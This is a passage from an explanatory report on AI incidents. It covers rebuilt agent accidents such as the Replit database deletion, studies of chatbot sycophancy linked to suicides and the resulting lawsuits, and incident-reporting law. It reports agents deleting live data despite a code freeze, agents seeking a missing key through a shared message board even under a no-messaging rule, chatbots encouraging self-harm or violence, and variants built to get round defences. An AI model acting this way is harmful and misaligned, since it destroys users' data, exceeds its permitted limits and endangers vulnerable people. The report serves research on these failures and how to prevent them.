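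Overall, the situation mattered more than the model. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained only 2%. The Replit case was an exception: the five models deleted the live records in about half of their sessions overall, but GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 repeated runs. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked for permission because of the freeze when they ran inside commercial coding products.

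Those products still failed in a less obvious case. A user's files had moved to Apple's cloud storage, leaving empty placeholders on the computer. In all three of their sessions, both products copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

### How much of the harm had no attacker

Wang and colleagues also classified 199 of the incidents by whether an attacker took part. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Of the 89 that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 88 had an attacker and 76 involved prompt injection.

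Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases. In 23 cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database it mistook for a test one, and in 21 it took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm. Agents broke an explicit rule, as one did at Replit, in only seven cases. In another case, an email assistant lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions when it shortened its record of a long conversation, and it then deleted more than 200 emails.

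In the registry, 34 of the 81 cases of realised harm by generative agents (42%) had no attacker, about half the 86% that Wang and colleagues found. Another 44 were attacks in the wild.

Selection rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which a malicious owner had set the agent to do harm, which covers most of the cyberattacks described earlier. They also left out cases in which the agent's own choice did not cause the harm. Their rules removed 45 verified incidents in total, and another 10 were attack campaigns that they counted separately from real-world harm. If all 55 had been harmful attacks, the share without an attacker would be

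62 / (72 + 55) ≈ 49%

so the 86% applies only to agents whose owners meant no harm. For those agents, accidents do seem to outnumber successful attacks, though accidents are also easier to notice than a quiet theft of data. For agents in general, the evidence supports something closer to an even split.

### Why the agents did it

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the harm by changing one thing at a time in the rebuilds that each model had failed most often. With no changes, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

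| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant note of the same length | 83–98% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Note gives the fact without its consequence | 58–82% |
| Task mentions the safe method | 17–60% |
| Note gives the fact and its consequence | 2–62% |

The notes appeared after each tool result. In the Replit rebuild, the full version was a warning that the tests delete the production database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, such warnings cut harm to one session in 40 (2.5%), while a note with only the fact left it at 58%. The irrelevant note is an important control, because any extra text might have made the agent more careful.

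Repeating the rule, as Lemkin did, helped surprisingly little, possibly because the agents didn't connect it with the step they were about to take. Running a test doesn't look like a change to live data unless the agent knows which database the test uses. In 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent's own text never identified the hazard before the harm, although in 64 of them a tool had already returned evidence of it.

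Wang and colleagues then returned to the first harmful step in each of 208 sessions and had the same model choose again after one edit to what it had read. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure in the task, did so in 63 sessions. In 53, a warning helped whether it came early or late, which suggests that the agent had not seen the hazard. The two groups overlap because a session can have several causes, and together they cover 94 of the 118 sessions.

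In another 42 sessions, the model kept making the mistake even when warned just before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. In 14 more sessions, the model made a mistake that it seldom repeated, and the remaining 34 have no clear explanation. Better information would therefore prevent many accidents, but some models would still cause a good many.

The Hugging Face case was harder to recreate because the break-in depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems. The researchers tested only its first step, in which agents began to coordinate. They gave 70 agents a task, and half of them lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for the key. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board still existed. In runs with a rule against messaging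 other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring that was not in the original report and may have encouraged the agents, so this rate can't be compared with the 11 of 35.

### Why injection defences miss these failures

An agent that runs a test on the wrong database is following the user's own instructions, so probes for injected text have nothing to detect. A model that resists every injection could still delete the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 injection sessions but did cause harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker.

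These results don't show that injection is less dangerous than accidents. Twelve rebuilds of well-known exploits, including EchoLeak, caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions, but the exploits came from published reports, so developers have had time to train models against them. Attackers who adapt to the target do much better, as Gray Swan's automated attacker did against Anthropic's models. Accidents don't adapt, so a fixed set of rebuilt cases tests them more fairly than it tests attacks.

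Wang and colleagues also tried defences that came from the incident reports or from the companies' own fixes. They gave them to about half of the rebuilds, with and without attackers, and then wrote variants designed to get round some of the defences. These are the totals for all five models:

| Defence | Harm with the defence | Harm in adapted variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
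| Checks on tools, such as spending limits or blocked paths | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

User confirmation worked every time it was tested, but the user was a program that approved only actions the task had asked for. A person who gets dozens of requests a day will approve some without reading them. Even an attentive person can approve a harmful step if it looks harmless. Lemkin didn't know the two databases were the same, so he might well have agreed to a request to run the tests. The request would need to include the consequence, as the successful warnings did.

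Confirmation can also keep agents from finishing tasks. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without, but the two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how confirmation affects task completion.

The warnings also have a practical weakness, which is that somebody has to know about a hazard to write one. Wang and colleagues knew about theirs because they had built it, but if Lemkin's team had known that development and production shared a database, it would presumably have separated them. Warnings are therefore most useful for known hazards that a company can't remove, or after a rebuild has exposed one. Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping live credentials in an account the agent can't use, which works even when nobody has foreseen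 the mistake. Replit's separation of databases is a version of this, and it seems the best protection against the kind of deletion Lemkin suffered.

### What a rebuild cannot establish

A successful rebuild of an incident shows that the blamed cause can produce the harm in the models tested, but it cannot show that it did so in the original incident, because few reports identify the model involved and only the company has the logs. In the Replit rebuild, the agent deletes the data by running a test, while SaaStr describes an agent that ran destructive commands after its queries returned no results. A shared database is dangerous in both cases, but different decisions may have led to the deletions.

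Failing to rebuild an incident does not show that the report of it was false. Seven of the 12 failures concern deletions or cloud systems, including a Terraform deletion that was probably the one at DataTalks.Club. Reports of such cases usually give the harmful command but little of the conversation before it, so the builders had to guess what led the agent to run it.

Those guesses can determine the result. As a check, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Both sets caused harm at nearly the same overall rate, but for 5 of the 11, the incident repeated in one version and not the other. Some disagreement is inevitable with about three sessions per incident. Even so, the totals are more reliable than the result for any one incident, unless that incident was run many times. In seven rebuilds that reproduced the incident, the control also differed from the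 incident version in more than the blamed cause.

The rates do not carry over directly to real products. Nearly all the sessions used the researchers' own simple agent, and each rebuild contains a hazard, whereas most real tasks do not. The harm rate of 18% to 33% is therefore the chance of a mistake in a situation that has already gone wrong for someone, and the chance in everyday work must be far lower.

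Fuller reports would remove some of these limits. In 11 of the 51 rebuilds that caused no harm in the main runs, the missing element was a product detail that the report had left out. Wang and colleagues note that reports seldom include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the last tool output before the harmful step. Companies usually have this information in their logs, which would be much better evidence than an apology written by the agent.

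## Chatbots and harm to the people who use them

A chatbot can contribute to serious harm even without access to tools. Some people have confided in a chatbot for months and then hurt themselves or someone else, and their families blame the chatbot's replies. These cases are harder to judge than the deletion of a database, because the harm depends on what the person believed and decided, and the person often had troubles before first using the chatbot. General surveys barely cover these cases, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits, company figures and a few collections of chat logs.

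### How a long conversation can go wrong

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This teaches chatbots to flatter users and endorse their beliefs, a habit researchers call sycophancy. It does little damage when someone wants praise for a poem, but it can be dangerous when someone believes a relative is spying on them.

The model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has agreed with a user 50 times, it is more likely to agree again. Developers have mostly tested safeguards on short exchanges, where no such pattern has built up. This plausibly explains why safeguards weaken in long conversations, but the explanation is partly conjecture.

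There is stronger evidence that safeguards weaken during long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, acknowledged such failures and promised safeguards that would stay reliable. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that Anthropic has described similar difficulties. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a model's safety on the first turn does not reliably predict its later behaviour, and notes that existing tests commonly last only three to ten turns. In that study the user was deliberately trying to get unsafe responses, which a person in distress usually isn't.

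Long conversations would be riskier even if safeguards did not weaken at all, because they give the model more chances to fail. Suppose that each reply has a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Over 200 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Tests also support the claim that models give way under pressure. In *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026), when users kept raising alternatives, models became less committed to their original answers and worse at recognising a correct answer. *AI Psychosis* (2026) studied delusion-related language over many turns and found that intervening during the conversation could limit how much it was amplified.

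*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of real cases. It examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition, but that definition includes summarising what the user said, which a good listener also does. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is a more informative figure.

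After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and received more affection. The last step in the account, that agreeable replies make a person's illness or despair worse, is reasonable but still mostly conjecture, because none of these studies compares users with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

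### The Raine family's lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August.

The family's law firm, Edelson (2026), summarises the complaint, which alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by the family's other lawyers, adds that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Both sources describe the conversations from the family's side only.

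The family's suit also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

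The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Two allege defective design and failure to warn under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. Two more allege the same faults under negligence law. The others are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which pursues claims Adam himself could have brought.

OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death "a tragedy" but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it.

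OpenAI also argued that Adam had violated its terms and conditions. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, described this argument as amazing and replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to the Bloomberg reporter Metz.

The two accounts of the conversations can both be true, because over several months a chatbot could recommend help more than 100 times and also write things that made matters worse.

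### What each side must prove

To establish strict liability, the Raines must first show that ChatGPT is a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a California court found Facebook more like a service, but a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy because they concerned specific design features. Character.AI has since settled, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. If ChatGPT is a service, the Raines would still have their negligence claims, but would have to prove that OpenAI failed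 to take reasonable care.

The family must also show that ChatGPT was defective, for example that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Families in similar suits against OpenAI blame ChatGPT's persistent memory, its human-like manner, and its tendency to agree with users and prolong conversations. Nobody programs a model's individual replies, so it may be hard to identify a design that would have prevented a particular one. The alleged failure to end dangerous conversations avoids this difficulty, because a company can add a cut-off without knowing why the model wrote what it did.

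Finally, the family must prove that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so his earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves defeat the claim. But they make it harder to show that the conversations changed what happened, and this seems to be the strongest part of OpenAI's defence.

The argument from the terms of use looks weaker. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, although a user's own fault can reduce the damages. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is hardly extraordinary. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that its system repeatedly detected the danger.

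"Misuse" also describes this case poorly because the person who died was the user. Crisis safeguards exist to protect users like him, so a rule against such use can't replace them. If ChatGPT replied as the family describes even though OpenAI had trained it to avoid such replies, the model misbehaved. If the replies resulted from a deliberate choice to make ChatGPT agreeable and engaging, the model worked as designed and the design was at fault. The same dispute arose over Grok.

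### The lawsuits in late 2026

On 3 February 2026, a judge combined Raine with 11 other suits for joint management and paused all 12 until a new judge took charge (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported combining the suits and Matthew Raine opposed it, perhaps because his case was the oldest. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

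The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, and that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still in dispute. The family is suing over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that the conversations with ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

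Eight state attorneys general used a different argument when they sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that the company claimed its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits to earlier ones against Meta. A claim about misleading statements may be easier to win than Raine, because it does not require proving what caused one person's death.

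### A killing linked to ChatGPT

One of the 12 suits the judge combined in February concerns violence against another person. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the allegation that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him.

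His mother's estate is suing OpenAI in state court over whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and his own estate is suing separately in federal court over whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to put the federal case on hold for the state case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Two juries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

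The suits in Soelberg's case allege that the chatbot strengthened the belief behind the violence, which makes the case different from typical misuse. This claim is the hardest part to prove, because a person who already feels watched may find confirmation almost anywhere.

Violence against others also raises the question of what the company should have known. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This defence would be weaker for a company whose own monitoring had flagged the user.

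### How many users show signs of crisis

The largest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third column below applies them to 700 million weekly users. According to the plaintiffs' filing in San Francisco Superior Court, OpenAI claimed to have passed that number in August 2025.

| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
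|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers of people cannot be added. The message share for suicide includes implicit signs as well as explicit ones, while the user share counts only explicit signs. OpenAI warns that small changes in method could alter the results considerably, because detecting something so rare inevitably produces false alarms. Detection also misses people who hide their intentions.

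OpenAI published these figures along with an update to its GPT-5 model. Clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that the new version gave 52% fewer undesirable answers. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new version met OpenAI's standards in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate does not represent everyday use.

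OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. This suggests that the problem of safeguards weakening as conversations go on is at least partly fixable, but OpenAI designed the test and set the standard. The company has since introduced safety summaries, which it says help ChatGPT recognise warning signs across separate conversations.

Moore and colleagues independently studied chatbot replies to people at risk, most of them sent before that update. They confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm and 82 expressed violent thoughts, then examined the chatbots' replies.

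| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the person's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper also gives 17% for encouraging violence in one passage. This may be a mix-up with the 16.7% for discouraging it, since the numbers are so close and the paper's introduction supports its other, higher figure for encouraging violence.

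These percentages describe a small group whose conversations had already gone badly. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and 81% of the conversations used GPT-4o. The results show that dangerous replies occurred in real use, but they can't show how often an average user in crisis receives one.

### Why these shares do not show that chatbots cause harm

Establishing whether ChatGPT harmed people in crisis would require a comparison, like the controls in the rebuilt agent incidents, that shows how the same people would have fared without it. OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of people who expressed suicidal intent, not a measure of harm, and many of them presumably felt that way before they opened the chat. A crisis hotline would have a far higher share of suicidal callers, but that wouldn't show that the hotline had made them suicidal.

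Suppose that talking to ChatGPT leaves 20,000 of the million or so people a week better off and 10,000 worse off. The reported share would be the same if those two numbers were reversed. Even in the favourable case, 10,000 people would have been harmed, so showing that ChatGPT helps on average would not refute the Raines' claim about their son.

Moore and colleagues cite other evidence of both benefit and harm. In a randomised trial, a generative therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. A review of psychiatric case notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The trial is weak evidence about the effects of using a general chatbot alone for months, and the case notes have no comparison group.

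OpenAI could get closer to an answer by rolling out future safety changes to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and comparing the groups. It would also need to know what happened to people after their chats ended, which chat logs rarely include.

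## How incidents are reported to companies and governments

A company's logs are often the best evidence of what an AI system did, but outsiders rarely see them unless the company publishes something or is sued. Bug bounties, product rules, state laws and data-breach laws now all address who should be told about an incident. Most were designed with either safety or security in mind, so an event can be urgent under one rule and not covered by another.

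### What companies accept as a security flaw

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a company's products. Companies without one may still publish a disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and sometimes promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Both usually list what is "in scope", meaning the kinds of problem the company will treat as a flaw.

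*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that make AI products, taken from lists by the market research firm Gartner. It found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. The first was Tripadvisor, which excluded its AI product from its bug bounty in 2018.

| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
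|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, companies accept a problem most readily when it breaks a traditional security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. Google explains that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI says that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

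Google's first reason makes sense if the aim is to protect users' accounts, but less sense if the aim is to protect people outside the session. The spies who deceived Claude in 2025 were also working in their own sessions, and their victims were organisations that may never have used Claude.

Companies may still accept reports of problems that their bounties don't cover. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct reports of AI problems to a separate form, address or team, but offer no reward. Google has a separate programme for abuse, and Anthropic has expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in its safeguards. A company may also fix an AI flaw when its policy doesn't mention AI, as the coding company Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw.

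Piao and colleagues also linked 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 47 of the companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only about 5% of all the companies accept such problems as reportable flaws. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft devote a lot of attention in their policies to model theft and to inputs crafted to make a model fail, which together account for less than 10% of the incidents.

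This comparison overstates the problem. A bounty that works gets flaws fixed before anyone exploits them, so model theft could be rare in the database partly because companies pay for reports about it. News outlets are also more likely to cover offensive or false output than a quiet theft. A company that paid for every report of a false answer would soon have more reports than it could read.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies set up a dedicated safety channel and track trends, but do not ask them to pay for such reports. These recommendations seem right. Someone who finds that a chatbot encourages a relative's delusions has nothing to submit to a security team, but the company should still want to know.

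### What the law requires

People who find a problem can choose whether to report it to the company. Governments have begun to impose duties on companies, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that most AI risk management is still voluntary. The table shows the situation in December 2026 and includes the EU's general data-breach rule for comparison.

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
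|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Waiting for the high-risk rules, due in 2027 and 2028 | Serious harm involving a high-risk AI system | 2 to 15 days | National authority or the EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
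| California's SB 53 | In force | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police or a similar agency in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services, plus police or a similar agency in an emergency |
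| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Breach of security affecting personal data | 72 hours | Data protection authority |

### The EU's delayed duty and its code of practice

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Ordinary chatbots and image generators are not in this category, so the article would not cover most of the incidents described in earlier sections.

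A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general reporting limit of 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

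Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Security teams usually want to repair a flaw at once, so a provider under attack would have good reason to report before the deadline.

Few companies, if any, have to report incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act yet. In July 2026, an amending regulation postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, but the reporting duty seems to cover no systems until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. Systems already on the market on those dates will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

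The Commission published draft guidance with a template for reports in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

The July changes also affect who receives a report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, a part of the Commission, will supervise most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. Providers of these systems will report directly to the office. Reports about a high-risk product that OpenAI built on its own model could therefore go to the AI Office, while reports about a similar product that another firm built on OpenAI's model would go to a national authority.

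A separate part of the AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can comply by following the code of practice in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which was drafted in the expectation that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since August 2025 and will be enforced from 2 August 2026.

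The code puts safety and security on one scale:

- Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- They have 10 days for a death.
- They have 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law.

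A breach is more urgent to report than a death because an attacker may still be inside a network on the fifth day, and an early report could protect the next victim.

Companies that sign the code must look for incidents in police reports, social media and incident databases. They must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed. Wang and colleagues found much of this information missing when they tried to reconstruct agent incidents from public accounts. However, the reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so researchers may not see them.

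### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only a few companies have done so. Its main triggers, as summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), are:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
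- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.

A fourth trigger, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The October 2026 theft from Binance exceeded the $1 billion threshold, but nobody has shown that a model contributed to it through such conduct.

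SB 53 sets a very high threshold for reporting security incidents. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the law would not require a report until someone was hurt, and by then it might be impossible to trace the injury to the stolen copy. The EU's code would require a report of the same theft within five days. SB 53 would not have required a report of the 2025 espionage campaign either, because no one is known to have suffered physical injury and no known loss came close to $1 billion.

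The argument for a high reporting threshold is that a small state office can read a few reports about disasters more carefully than thousands about minor failures. This is reasonable for injuries but less convincing for stolen model weights, since such thefts should be rare and an early warning is valuable.

The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, also lets members of the public file a report. California's public records law does not apply to reports from developers, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027.

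New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought its definitions close to California's, but the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Failing to report can cost up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. The Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace such state rules, so either state's reporting duty could change.

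### Data-breach law and the OECD's common form

The GDPR's rules on reporting data breaches apply whether or not AI was involved. Under Article 33, an organisation that holds personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The definition of a breach includes the accidental destruction of data as well as theft, so the rules cover many accidents as well as attacks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk is high.

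All of these deadlines depend on someone noticing the incident, so none would have sped up the discovery of the false police tip that Claude submitted in July 2026. Anthropic found the tip in its logs about ten weeks later.

To make incident reports comparable, the OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what kind of AI system was involved. The framework is a template that governments can adapt, so it doesn't set a reporting deadline or name an authority to receive reports.

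The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the EU's draft guidance aims to align with international work such as the OECD's incident monitor. A shared form would make it much easier to combine reports from several countries, but it would not determine when a report should be filed. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies consistently assessing what counts as "serious" as a key difficulty.

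### A hospital's deleted records

A hypothetical case shows how the reporting channels work together. A hospital in the EU buys an assistant from a small software firm, which built it on a large American developer's model. Someone sends the hospital a referral letter with hidden instructions, which the assistant follows, deleting thousands of patient records. No patient is physically hurt, and the hospital restores most of the records from a backup, but it loses two days of notes.

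The hospital has the clearest duties. It must report a personal data breach within 72 hours and may have to inform its patients. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law also requires larger hospitals to send an early warning within 24 hours if the disruption is significant. The software firm, which processes the data on the hospital's behalf, must tell the hospital without undue delay once it learns of the breach.

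The software firm probably has nothing to report under Article 73 of the AI Act, because an assistant that manages records is unlikely to be high-risk and the high-risk rules do not apply yet. If the assistant were a medical device and the incident happened after August 2028, the Act would require the firm to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Reports of physical harm to patients would go to the regulator under the separate rules for medical devices.

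If the model's developer has signed the code, it would probably have to report this to the AI Office within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. But the five days start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. Under the code, signatories should make it easy for other firms to report incidents to them, but the code can't require the hospital or its supplier to report anything.

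Suppose instead that the letter was harmless and the assistant deleted the records by mistake, as Replit's agent did. The patients lose the same notes, but some of the duties change.

| Who might hear | Hidden instructions in the letter | The assistant's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Yes, from the hospital | Yes, from the hospital |
| Cybersecurity authority | Yes, if the disruption is significant | Yes, if the disruption is significant |
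| AI Office | Probably, within five days | Only if the harm is serious enough, within 15 days |
| National authority under Article 73 | No | No |
| California and New York | No | No |
| Bug bounty | Often, if the firm has one | Probably out of scope |

The authorities most certain to hear of the deletion are the least likely to learn much about the AI, because what they receive is a data-breach notification. It describes the nature of the breach, the people affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. It does not have to include the model's version or the wording of the hidden instructions, which another hospital would need to protect itself.

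Most failed attempts would go unreported. If the same letter reached 50 hospitals and worked at two, the authorities might receive two reports of deleted records, perhaps in different countries, with nothing to connect them. The other 48 hospitals would usually have no duty to report anything. The code calls for data on near misses only in reports on incidents that did happen.

### One reporting system or several

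The main argument for a single system is that people often don't know at first what kind of incident they have. The hospital would see only that its records were gone. Finding the instructions in the letter might take days, and by then the shortest deadlines would have passed. A single system could also connect the two deletions. Anyone investigating the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal would likewise need both OpenAI's records and the government's.

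Supporters of separate systems worry most about unfixed flaws. When the PHP flaws became public early, website owners had to rush to protect themselves. The details of a flaw are more likely to leak when more offices hold them, and a central collection would be an attractive target for spies. The risk is greater with prompt injection because developers may never fully fix it, so some details could remain dangerous for years.

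The work also requires different skills. A security engineer can try to reproduce a data leak and confirm that a repair works, but judging whether a chatbot worsened someone's illness takes a clinician, who may need to read months of conversations. Google makes a similar argument for its separate abuse channel. It says the risk of abuse is often part of what makes a product useful, so the usual process of finding and patching a bug does not fit.

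The words "safety" and "security" don't reliably show which incidents an organization handles. A bug bounty would usually reject a complaint about fraud or abusive images as a safety matter, but both fall under "security" at the UK's AI Security Institute, which dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025. The government announced the new name together with a criminal misuse team that the institute would run jointly with the interior ministry. The EU code's drafters noted in 2025 that the institute had no regulation to enforce, so the new name did not give companies another body they had to report to.

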